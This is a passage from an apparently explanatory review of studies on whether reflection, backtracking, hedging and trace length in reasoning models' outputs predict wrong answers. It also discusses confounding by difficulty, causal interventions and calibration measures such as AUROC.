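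The best version, which added DASH to a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, reached an average accuracy of 59.45% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.13% for Dr. GRPO alone and 56.95% for ordinary GRPO. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points on MinervaMath, where the model had one attempt per problem, but fell by 2.8 points on AIME 2025. Compared with Dr. GRPO alone, abandonment phrases fell by 41% and hedging by 14%, while response length hardly changed. Contradiction phrases rose by 13%, which Lee and colleagues interpret as the model catching more of its mistakes. The large drop in abandonment phrases, the signal most associated with failure, came with a gain of only 1.3 points in average accuracy, which suggests that most of the association is not causal.

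### When the backtracking happens

Counts also don't show where in a trace the model reconsiders. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied this in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. They had the same model, with reasoning switched off, label each line of a trace as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting. The model also output a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each label, and they used the score for "backtracking" as a measure of its severity. They had no human labels to check these scores against.

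Backtracking was common even in successful traces. On AIME 2024, at least 77% of right traces and about 98% of wrong ones contained a line scoring 50 or more. At thresholds of 20 to 40, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones, so an early correction is not a sign of failure. Nor does this show that early doubt makes a right answer more likely, because right traces are much shorter and their first backtrack has to come sooner.

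The traces differed more at the end. At these thresholds, 4% to 5% of lines in the last twentieth of AIME 2024 traces with right answers were backtracks, compared with 21% to 25% in traces with wrong answers. Length alone can't produce this difference, because the comparison uses relative position.

Backtracks in wrong traces were also more clustered. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi grouped successive backtracks into a burst if each began within 500 words of the last. Right traces on AIME 2024 averaged about 1.9 bursts of two or more backtracks, and wrong ones about 4.7. Much of that difference reflects length, since wrong traces were about 2.6 times as long. The share of backtracks in such bursts is more informative. It was 70% to 73% in right traces and 92% to 93% in wrong ones.

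A plain count of backtracks doesn't show whether they come in bursts or where the last one occurs. For example, one trace might have six backtracks spaced 1,500 words apart, each repairing a mistake before the solution moves on. Another might have none for 9,000 words and then six within 600 words as its argument fails.

In practice, however, counting backtracks worked about as well as looking for bursts. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained filters to discard traces that were likely to be wrong, and tested them on problems not used in training. The traces kept by a filter based only on the number of backtracks were 79.2% accurate on AIME 2024 and 69.4% on AIME 2025. A filter based on bursts reached 77.8% and 68.0% and discarded slightly more traces. Discarding every trace over 12,000 words did better than both filters, at 80.6% and 71.7%. Bursts may describe how a trace fails without being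 needed to detect the failure.

Another filter, which used only the backtracking in the first 2,000 words, supports the point about early corrections. It discarded 22% of the AIME 2024 traces, but the accuracy of the rest was 73.5%, almost the same as the 73.2% without any filter.

### Abandoned ideas and repeated checks

A trace can be full of reflections because the model drops a promising approach before reaching an answer, or because it has an answer and keeps checking it. More persistence would help in the first case, while stopping earlier would help in the second, at least if the answer is right.

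*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* calls the first case underthinking. In its main example, QwQ-32B-Preview begins a geometry problem with an approach that could work but drops it after 411 tokens. It then tries 24 more approaches over another 7,270 tokens and finally guesses.

Frequent changes of approach might also mean that the model has no good idea. To test this, the researchers divided wrong responses into approaches and gave each approach, along with the correct answer, to two other reasoning models. An approach counted as correct if at least one model was fully confident that it led to the answer. By this test, more than 70% of wrong responses contained a correct approach.

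That figure is probably too high. In a validation test, the judges accepted about 18% of approaches that had produced a wrong answer. If such errors are independent, a response with six bad approaches has about a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges accept.

The researchers also directly tested the effect of switching between approaches by making words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each approach. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although its switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response. Premature switching therefore seems to cause some errors in the weaker model but few in the stronger one.

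*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* includes an example of repeated checking in a trace about seating eight people around a table when three of them want to sit together. The model's first approach is sound and complete, and gives the right answer, 720. The errors begin when the model checks this answer with another method and gets 240. It returns to the comparison many times, and by the twentieth round has a third answer, 480.

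### Why wrong traces grow long

The simplest reason is that a model tends to stop when an answer passes its check, and wrong answers pass less often. As an invented example, suppose a model proposes an answer, checks it, and starts over if the check fails. The check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On an easy problem, 90% of proposals are right and the model needs an average of 1.2 rounds. On a hard problem, only 10% are right and it needs an average of 3.7. If the model attempts both problems equally often, right final answers take an average of 1.8 rounds and wrong ones take 3.6.

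Yet on either problem alone, right and wrong answers take the same number of rounds. Wrong answers take more rounds on average only because most of them come from the hard problem. Real models differ from this example, since *ShorterBetter* (2025) found that wrong traces were longer even among attempts at the same problem.

Training may widen the length gap between wrong and right answers. Standard GRPO divides the credit or penalty for a response by its length in tokens. A total penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 per token in one of 10,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that this favors longer wrong answers whenever the model also gets the problem right in at least one attempt. The Dr. GRPO variant removes the division.

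Some wrong traces are long because the model is stuck in a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a trace as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When OpenThinker3-1.5B always chose the most probable token, it looped in 51% of attempts at the hardest AIME problems and 13% at the easiest. In one trace, it repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and restarted. Looping largely disappeared when the researchers made the choice of tokens more random.

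Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that reflection markers such as "but" and "wait" became unusually frequent just before a trace began to loop, repeating its statements. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in this way on 45% of a set of tasks chosen to provoke loops, but on only 7% of AIME 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, did so on 0.3% of the provoking tasks and never on AIME 2025.

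A few looping traces can distort an average. If 95 wrong traces contain 20 markers each and five looping ones contain 2,000 each, the mean is 119 but the median is 20. Results for small distilled models are most at risk of this distortion, especially when researchers report only means.

Finally, most tests impose a token limit and count a trace as wrong if it reaches the limit without a final answer. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of responses, and accuracy was 51.55%. Doubling the limit reduced the share cut off to 3.0% and raised accuracy to 92.04%, without making the model any more capable. Lee and colleagues show two traces in which the untrained model states the correct answer several times, keeps checking, and runs out of tokens before giving it as the final answer.

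A token limit can make wrong answers have longer traces on average, even if length and correctness are otherwise unrelated. Suppose traces are spread evenly between 0 and 20,000 tokens, and 75% would end in a right answer whatever their length. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the longest fifth are cut off and count as wrong. Right traces now average 8,000 tokens and wrong ones 12,000. Truncation can't explain the whole pattern, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that wrong responses are still longer among those well below the limit. But truncation can also affect measures of timing. A trace that finishes normally often ends by restating its answer, while one that is cut off may end in the middle of a search. Including truncated traces will therefore make late backtracking look more typical of wrong answers.

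## Do wrong answers still contain more reflection when the question is the same?

Wrong traces come mostly from hard questions, which also tend to produce more reflection markers. Wrong traces would therefore contain more reflection than right ones even if hesitation were unrelated to whether a particular attempt succeeds. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor, here difficulty, affects both of the things being compared, here reflection and correctness.

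An invented example with two questions shows how large the effect can be. A model attempts each question 100 times. It gets the easy question right 90 times, and every trace contains 2 reflections, whether right or wrong. It gets the hard question right 30 times, and every trace contains 10 reflections. Across both questions, the 80 wrong traces average (10 × 2 + 70 × 10) / 80 = 9 reflections, and the 120 right ones average (90 × 2 + 30 × 10) / 120 = 4. Wrong traces average more than twice as many reflections as right ones, but the count can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either question.

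Confounding can even reverse a relationship. Suppose right traces contain more reflections than wrong ones on both questions, with 3 versus 1 on the easy question and 12 versus 9 on the hard one. With the same numbers of right and wrong answers as before, wrong traces still average 8 reflections across both questions, while right ones average only 5.25.

A within-question comparison avoids this problem by comparing only traces that answer the same question. To combine many questions, a researcher can subtract each question's average count from the count of every trace for that question, do the same for correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and correlate the two sets of differences. In the first example, the count differences are all zero because every trace has exactly its question's average count. The method needs several traces per question, and questions that a model always or never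 solves contribute nothing.

### Sixteen attempts at each question

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for ten reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two of its distillations, three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 300 questions from HARP, a collection of US mathematics competition problems, and for each of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The 300 HARP questions included 50 at each of six difficulty levels.

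They measure reflection by the review ratio, the share of a trace's characters in review passages. A program split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, labeled each passage. A passage is progress if it produces information that later steps rely on, and review if it reads, checks, restates, deletes or rewinds earlier material. Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't rise just because a trace is longer. It also includes much more than visible doubt. In 30 traces that the researchers labeled themselves, 64% of the text was review. Maverick agreed with them on about 89% of the text, and most of its errors came from labeling review as progress.

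After Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's average, shorter traces and lower review ratios correlated with right answers for most models. The correlations were most consistent at the three hardest levels of HARP. Results were mixed on easier questions, where longer traces and more review occasionally correlated with right answers for some of the DeepSeek models. The review ratio was also a less consistent predictor within the difficulty levels of GPQA-Diamond. A second statistical model, which gave each question its own baseline, gave results consistent with the correlations. Confounding by difficulty therefore can't fully explain the relationship for most of these models. The strength of the remaining relationship is hard to judge because the paper shows the correlations as shades of color, without numbers.

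Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception. In mathematics, its answers were more often right when the trace contained more review, so heavy checking there does not suggest a wrong answer the way it does in the other models.

For every model except Claude, Feng and colleagues generated the 16 traces for each question at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. They subtracted the average for each question, but not for each temperature. If a higher temperature makes traces both more rambling and less accurate, some of the correlation comes from temperature.

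The choice of measure also matters. When Feng and colleagues used the share of passages labeled as review, which is closer to a count of reflections, the relationship with accuracy was weaker and less stable than with their preferred measure, described below. They also had a language model judge whether each passage of review gave a specific reason for the check, such as a mismatch between two results, or only a generic one, such as wanting to be sure. Neither the kind of reason nor the position of review in the trace was consistently related to accuracy across models.

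### Abandoned branches

Feng and colleagues suspected that length and review are surface signs of how much of a trace goes to attempts that the model later abandons. To measure this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched off, convert each trace into a graph with one node per step and mark each node as a successful or failed attempt. The failed-step fraction is the number of failed nodes divided by the total number of nodes, so a trace with 20 steps, 6 of them on abandoned branches, has a fraction of 0.3. "Failed" means only that the model abandoned the attempt, so a trace with a fraction of 0 can still end in a wrong answer.

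Among answers to the same question, those with a lower failed-step fraction were more likely to be correct. This held for all ten models on both datasets, including Claude in mathematics. Claude's traces can apparently contain a lot of checking without many abandoned attempts, and only the abandoned attempts are associated with wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the measures could help select correct answers. For each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, they generated 64 traces per model and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over choosing a trace at random. Choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review (for Claude, the most) also helped most models, though usually by less.

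The test shows that the measure predicts correctness among attempts at the same question. It isn't causal evidence, although they describe it that way, because choosing one trace from 64 doesn't change how the model wrote any of them. The measure would still predict correctness if abandoned branches were only a by-product of failure.

In a repeat on 180 harder HARP questions, choosing Qwen's shortest trace or the one with the least review lowered accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included these questions, so they rely on the other two datasets. But prior exposure doesn't obviously explain why the shortest trace would be wrong every time. Empty or broken traces could also produce a result of zero, because they would always rank first on both measures.

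The editing test comes closer to showing a cause. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-OSS-120B and located the first and last failed branch in each. They had the model continue eight times from each of three versions of the trace: one that stopped at the end of the failed branch, one that stopped before the branch, and one that replaced the branch with a short summary. The table shows how many continuations reached the right answer.

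| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch continues to bias what the model writes after it backtracks. In three of the four rows, summarizing the branch worked nearly as well as removing it, which suggests that the long text of the attempt hurts accuracy more than the information that it failed.

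Part of the gain may come simply from restarting the model at an earlier point, which gives it another chance to avoid the mistake that led to its wrong answer. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses a similar design without singling out failed branches. For 131 MATH-500 questions that every model in the study sometimes solved, it cuts wrong traces at every 10% of their length, from 10% to 90%, and measures how accuracy declines as the model has to continue from more of the failed attempt. A fair control for the editing test would remove an equally long stretch of apparently sound steps from the same wrong traces. The editing test also removes a mistaken attempt together with any doubts the model expressed about it, so it can't show that the doubts did harm.

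Other evidence suggests that abandoning a branch is often harmless. In *ARBOR* (2026), traces with an abandoned branch were about as likely to end in a wrong answer as traces without one. The model returned to the branch in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, and often found another route when it didn't. The main drawback was the extra tokens used in between. Both results can hold if wrong answers are more likely only when abandoned branches dominate the trace.

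### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used a stricter definition of reflection and found a larger difference. They looked for "reasoning shifts", where a model expresses doubt and then materially changes its plan. A trace had to contain a cue such as "wait" or "scratch that", and GPT-4o had to judge that the model went on to reject its earlier idea, switch methods or resolve a contradiction. Unclear cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test traces, although pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

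In their main experiments, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They tested the model at 20 points during training and at four temperatures, with eight attempts per problem each time. Of the resulting 723,200 traces, those with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for those without one.

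Most of that contrast comes from Rush Hour. The model almost never solved these puzzles, with or without a shift, and its traces on them contained shifts far more often than its traces on the other tasks. Rush Hour supplied about 83% of traces with a shift but only 41% of those without. Excluding these puzzles, accuracy is about 15% for traces with a shift and 28% for traces without one. The gap in percentage points hardly changes, but the ratio between the two accuracies falls from more than six to about two.

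Results differ across the remaining tasks. The table below also includes two larger models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested only on mathematics. The last column comes from a regression that uses a separate baseline for each problem and adjusts for temperature.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without shift | Accuracy with shift | Raw difference (points) | Difference on the same problem (points) |
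|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +10.5 | +3.3 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

In mathematics, between a fifth and a half of the raw difference remains when comparing answers to the same problem. The regression may understate the effect on problems that a model solves only some of the time, because problems it always or never solves pull the average toward zero. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate overall, but not reliably so when compared on the same clue. At the highest temperature the relationship reversed, and traces with a shift were 3.1 points less accurate on the same clue.

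(An appendix also lists effects for the small model at each of the three lower temperatures, and in mathematics these are about one point or less. They equal the raw difference multiplied by the share of traces with a shift, so they don't appear to be adjusted for the problem and are not evidence that the effect disappears.)

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are less reliable. The main text gives its shift rate on MATH-500 as 0.00% to 0.25%, depending on temperature, but the table it cites gives 4.70% to 5.17%. According to the table, the model was right in 17% to 25% of traces with a shift and 53% to 56% of those without. Both ranges are far below DeepSeek-R1's usual score on this benchmark, so strict grading or cut-off answers may have lowered them.

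Both shift rates also look low compared with Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's finding that most traces contain backtracking, whether the answer is right or wrong. The studies use different definitions and examine different amounts of text. The judge in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study saw only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, which is a small part of a long trace.

### People and models on the same puzzles

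People also spend more time on hard problems, so their solving times can be compared with the length of models' traces. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed data that de Varda and colleagues had released on people and six open reasoning models. The main task was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. The five models with enough data tended to write somewhat longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer (correlations of 0.16 to 0.30).

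People and models differed, however, in how length related to success. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones. (These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients.) The human data also show opposing effects like those in the second invented example. People failed more often on puzzles that took them longer, but within a puzzle, longer attempts were more often successful. The two effects nearly cancelled, so a pooled comparison showed almost no difference.

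Wang's explanation is that people often give up when more work seems unlikely to help, whereas a model continues. The record of people's actions partly supports this. Among their failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early and others worked hard without success.

The direction was the same on INTUIT, a test of intuitive reasoning about short stories, although the human difference was not statistically significant. On Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations, longer attempts were more likely to succeed for both people and models when Wang analyzed each group separately. But each model made only five to eight errors on that test, too few to conclude much.

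Wang also measured hedging, counting words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters. The regression compared right and wrong traces, holding the puzzle, model and trace length constant. On H-ARC, wrong traces had 0.435 more hedges per 1,000 characters, or about 17 more in a trace of 40,000 characters, and the difference was statistically significant. On Cortes the estimate was larger, at 0.817, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explicit retractions, such as "scratch that", did not differ significantly between right and wrong traces on either task.

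The H-ARC result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found the same density of hedging in right and wrong traces of similar length. They studied one small model on AIME problems and did not compare traces on the same problem, so the task, the models or the method could explain the disagreement.

Holding the puzzle constant also controls for less in Wang's data than in Feng and colleagues' study, because the data contain only one trace per model for each puzzle and the comparison is therefore between different models. A puzzle might be easy for one model and very hard for another, and the second model would then both hedge more and fail. The regression removes each puzzle's average difficulty and each model's usual amount of hedging, but a puzzle's difficulty for a particular model remains a confounder. Right answers were also scarce, at about 15% of the scored H-ARC traces.

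### Cause, symptom or common origin

If wrong traces contain somewhat more reflection even on the same question, there are three possible explanations. Reflection might cause errors, for example by leading a model to drop a right answer. A model might reflect because its attempt is already going badly. Or an earlier mistake might produce both the reflection and the wrong answer. The third explanation is a special case of the second, but it adds the prediction that correcting the mistake should reduce both hesitation and wrong answers.

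Only interventions can separate these readings. The simplest is to change how much a model reflects on a fixed set of questions. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) started from the usual observation that accuracy falls as reflection becomes more frequent. They suspected that difficulty was a confounder, so they looked for a way to control reflection directly. They took the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the first token of each step in a trace. The average difference in activations between steps with reflection phrases and steps without them gave a "reflection direction". Subtracting a multiple of this direction at the start of each new step makes the model reflect less, and adding a multiple makes it reflect more.

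The tests covered QwQ-32B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on GSM8K and MATH-500. The strongest suppression of reflection shortened traces by 21% to 49%. Accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.1 and 3.8 points, whereas it should have risen if reflection were a major cause of error. Increasing reflection lengthened traces by 33% to 185% and changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. On these benchmarks, most of the additional reflection is neither harmful nor useful.

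The models answered 86% to 97% of these questions correctly, so the experiment provides less evidence about hard problems, where the within-question relationship is strongest. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* is the main source of evidence for harm on such problems, but that harm comes from leaving an approach too soon rather than from checking a result. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study, prompting models to reconsider raised accuracy in mathematics for both Qwen models, though not for Llama. The general claim that reflection causes error therefore has little support, although switching approaches too soon does seem to make weaker models miss some right answers.

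Evidence for an earlier mistake comes from *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studied how errors lead to further errors. One language model located the errors in each trace, and another judged which earlier error, if any, had led to each one. An error with no earlier source is a root. The researchers then corrected selected errors by hand. If they fixed only later errors, the root kept producing new ones, but fixing the root made new errors appear much more slowly, even if the root had already led to several others. They counted only errors, so the experiment doesn't show that reflections also became rarer.

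Another experiment shows why a model can repeatedly express doubt without recovering. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made a mistake early in the trace. The model made a genuine correction 67% of the time while it was still working on its first solution. During later solutions, 64% of its responses were what they call fake corrections, in which the wording changes but the faulty reasoning continues, and another 31% did not correct the error at all, leaving about 5% that were genuine corrections.

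Models also rarely recovered unprompted. Based on Jiang and colleagues' figures for five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in about 1% to 8% of cases. They also warn that later solutions mislead the model in up to 21% of cases, but their percentages exclude every case where the first and later solutions were both right. The true risk of losing a right answer must therefore be lower, but it can't be calculated from their figures.

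The most direct test of whether hesitation and error share a cause is the letter-counting experiment by Dang and colleagues, in which planting a false belief in the model made it write more and err more often. The model wasn't told to check more, so both changes followed from the belief. The experiment covered only one model, and it measured total length, so it can't show how much of the added text was reflection. Together with Yan and colleagues' results, it suggests that hesitation mostly accompanies an attempt that has already gone wrong. It is less certain that one identifiable mistake usually causes the hesitation, since a model can also struggle with a hard problem because it never finds a workable approach.

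## How well does reflection predict error, and is it calibrated?

Hesitation could help a reader decide which answers to check first if wrong answers usually show more of it than right ones. Using it to estimate the probability that a particular answer is wrong also requires calibration. For example, about 30% of the answers with an estimated 30% risk of error should be wrong.

Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a score puts a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gets 50 and a perfect ranking gets 100.

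### Trace length and stated confidence

The broadest test so far measured the length of the trace rather than the reflections in it. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) compared length with verbalised confidence, the confidence a model states when asked. They tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, most of which cover general knowledge, science or medicine. One prompt asked for confidence as a phrase between "almost no chance" and "almost certain", another as a number from 0 to 100, and a third as separate figures for the model's five best guesses.

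The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the ten datasets and three prompts. The two Qwen2.5 models are conventional models from the same family.

| Model | Verbalised confidence | Trace length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.5 | 60.1 | 68.4 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 72.5 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 72.6 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
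| R1-Distill-32B | 69.8 | 67.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.4 | 56.6 | 62.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | 65.4 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 60.7 | 62.2 | 64.9 |

For all six reasoning models, trace length predicts error with an AUROC within three points of verbalised confidence, and for four of them its AUROC is slightly higher. It works about as well when the prompt doesn't mention confidence. With OpenThinker2-32B, for example, its AUROC was 73.5 when the model was prompted only for an answer and 73.8 when it was also prompted for a confidence score.

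Devic and colleagues combined the trace-length and stated-confidence scores by rescaling each to the same mean and spread across a dataset's responses, then adding them. The sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 cases for the 32B models, so length and stated confidence carry partly different information. Among OpenThinker2-32B's answers with the same stated confidence, those with longer traces were still more likely to be wrong. The rescaling needs no answer key, but it needs a batch of responses to similar questions, so a single trace isn't enough.

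Devic and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens in these tests, so cut-off traces may account for some of the result. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by excluding responses that ran out of tokens. They tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Trace length had an average AUROC of 68.6. The median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but their lengths overlapped heavily across the two groups.

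An AUROC of this size is useful to a reviewer, but modest. If they check answers from the longest trace to the shortest, about 42% of the answers they check will be wrong, averaged over different stopping points, compared with about 25% in random order.

### Counting hesitant words

A count of reflections might predict error better than trace length does, because it leaves out ordinary working. Devic and colleagues came closest to testing this. They counted how often each trace contained forking tokens, where the model's next-token probabilities are, on average, spread over many options (high entropy). For each model and dataset, they used the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy among those that appeared in at least 20 responses.

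The results below are AUROC averages over the ten datasets. They come from a separate run that sampled tokens more randomly and had a limit of 8,192 tokens. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to its whole response.

| Score | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker2-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 59.5 | 72.8 | 69.3 |
| Forking tokens | 58.6 | 73.8 | 69.9 |
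| Length and forking tokens | 60.6 | 73.9 | 70.2 |
| Sequence probability | 63.0 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Best single token | 57.9 | 72.4 | 70.2 |

Counting one word did almost as well as counting 50. For OpenThinker2-32B, the best single token was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets, "Alternatively" on two and "considering" on one. For Skywork-OR1-32B, it was usually "perhaps". These results somewhat overstate how well a single word does, because Devic and colleagues picked the best of 50 tokens for each dataset after seeing which worked best.

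Forking tokens are also a loose measure of hesitation. Skywork-OR1-32B's list includes "maybe" and "perhaps", but also "Are", "outline" and "Another", and "wait" ranks only 33rd.

Devic and colleagues conclude that forking tokens are a key reason why length predicts error. The number of forking tokens in a trace does correlate strongly with its length, with a median rank correlation well above 0.8 across datasets. But the correlation would also be high if long traces simply contained more of every common word. For OpenThinker2-32B, combining the count with length raised AUROC by only 0.1 over the count alone, so the two scores are nearly interchangeable.

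A fixed list of six words ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or") also scored within two points of length for every 32B reasoning model. This is weaker evidence for hesitation than it appears, because the search pattern for "or", as printed in the paper, also matches the end of words such as "for" and "factor". Much of the count therefore probably has nothing to do with doubt.

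Comparing traces of similar length is a better way to find out what the words add. Braun and colleagues sorted each model's responses on each benchmark into ten bands by token count, computed AUROC within each band and averaged the results. Length itself drops to 52.4 under this procedure, as it must, because traces in the same band hardly differ in length. They also scored each trace by how many different words it contained from a published list of 61 expressions of uncertainty:

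| Model | All traces | Traces of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 55.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 60.4 | 54.4 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 63.4 | 58.6 |

Among traces of similar length, these words predict error only slightly better than guessing. But the list includes words like "ambiguous", "inconclusive" and "dubious", which come from research on written prose, and about 77% of Gemma 4's traces contain none of them. A list built around "wait" and "maybe" might do better, though Lee and colleagues' results conflict with Wang's on whether wrong traces contain more hedging than right ones of similar length.

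Braun and colleagues also tried subtracting the number of words that express certainty. AUROC then fell below 50 for all three models. This implies that wrong traces also contain more of those words, so a confident tone is not evidence that an answer is right.

### Difficulty, training and padding

Devic and colleagues tested whether trace length predicts error only because hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers. They ran OpenThinker2-32B on 10,000 mathematics questions from DeepMath-103k, which sorts questions into difficulty levels based on GPT-4o ratings. Within every level, including the hardest, trace length predicted error better than chance.

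This rules out only part of the explanation. Two questions that GPT-4o places at the same level can differ greatly in how often OpenThinker2-32B gets them wrong. The model also answered each question only once, so this check is weaker than comparing several answers to the same question. But someone deciding which answers to review doesn't need to know whether a long trace reflects a hard question or a poor attempt at an easy one.

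The pattern could also come from training, because GRPO can favor long wrong answers. All six reasoning models learned directly or indirectly from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they could have inherited this bias. Devic and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, which corrects for the bias. They tested both versions after 192 training steps.

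The average AUROC of trace length rose from 55.8 before training to 58.5 with GRPO and 59.1 with Dr. GRPO, so length becomes more predictive even without the bias. But these increases of about three points are small compared with the 7 to 14 points between the 32B reasoning models and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. About 70% of the increase with Dr. GRPO came from two of the ten datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which both ask short factual questions. On NonambigQA, length only went from worse than chance (43.4) to roughly chance (51.6). The experiment shows that the bias isn't necessary for the pattern, but it doesn't show how much the bias contributes in models that had far more training.

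Braun and colleagues made traces longer without giving the model anything new to consider. They had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is, with an empty trace. They then filled the trace with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, and confirmed at each length that the model still preferred the same answer.

The answer and its correctness were fixed, so a good measure of risk should not have changed. Measures that add up uncertainty over all tokens rose with the padding, while those that average it fell because the model could easily predict each next number. Trace length fails the test by definition, since the answer with the longest count would get the highest risk score.

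A count of reflection markers would pass the test if the padding is a list of numbers, because the list contains no markers. It would fail if the padding consisted of unnecessary checks, which are much closer to what models write on easy problems.

### Where prediction weakens

Devic and colleagues tested only models built on Qwen2.5, and they warn that some of their findings may be specific to that family. Later results from Braun and colleagues ease this concern for trace length, which had an AUROC of 70.1 for Gemma 4, 67.7 for Qwen3.5 and 67.8 for Magistral 1.1. Braun and colleagues did not count forking tokens, so the evidence on those still comes from Qwen models.

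Errors also tend to be harder to predict when a model is often wrong. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the 32B reasoning models were right 39% to 46% of the time, and the AUROC of length was between 55 and 64, depending on the model and prompt. On TriviaQA, they were right 76% to 80% of the time, and the AUROC was between 72 and 85. When a multiple-choice test is too hard for a model, many of the model's right answers may be lucky guesses, with traces that look much like those behind its wrong answers.

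Low accuracy does not fully explain why length predicts errors poorly on some datasets. Length predicted errors fairly well on NonambigQA, with an AUROC between 65 and 75, although the models answered only slightly more than half of the questions correctly. It did worse on FolkTexts, where accuracy was above 70%. FolkTexts asks whether a person described in US census data earns more than a certain amount. The description does not fully determine the answer, so more reasoning cannot settle it.

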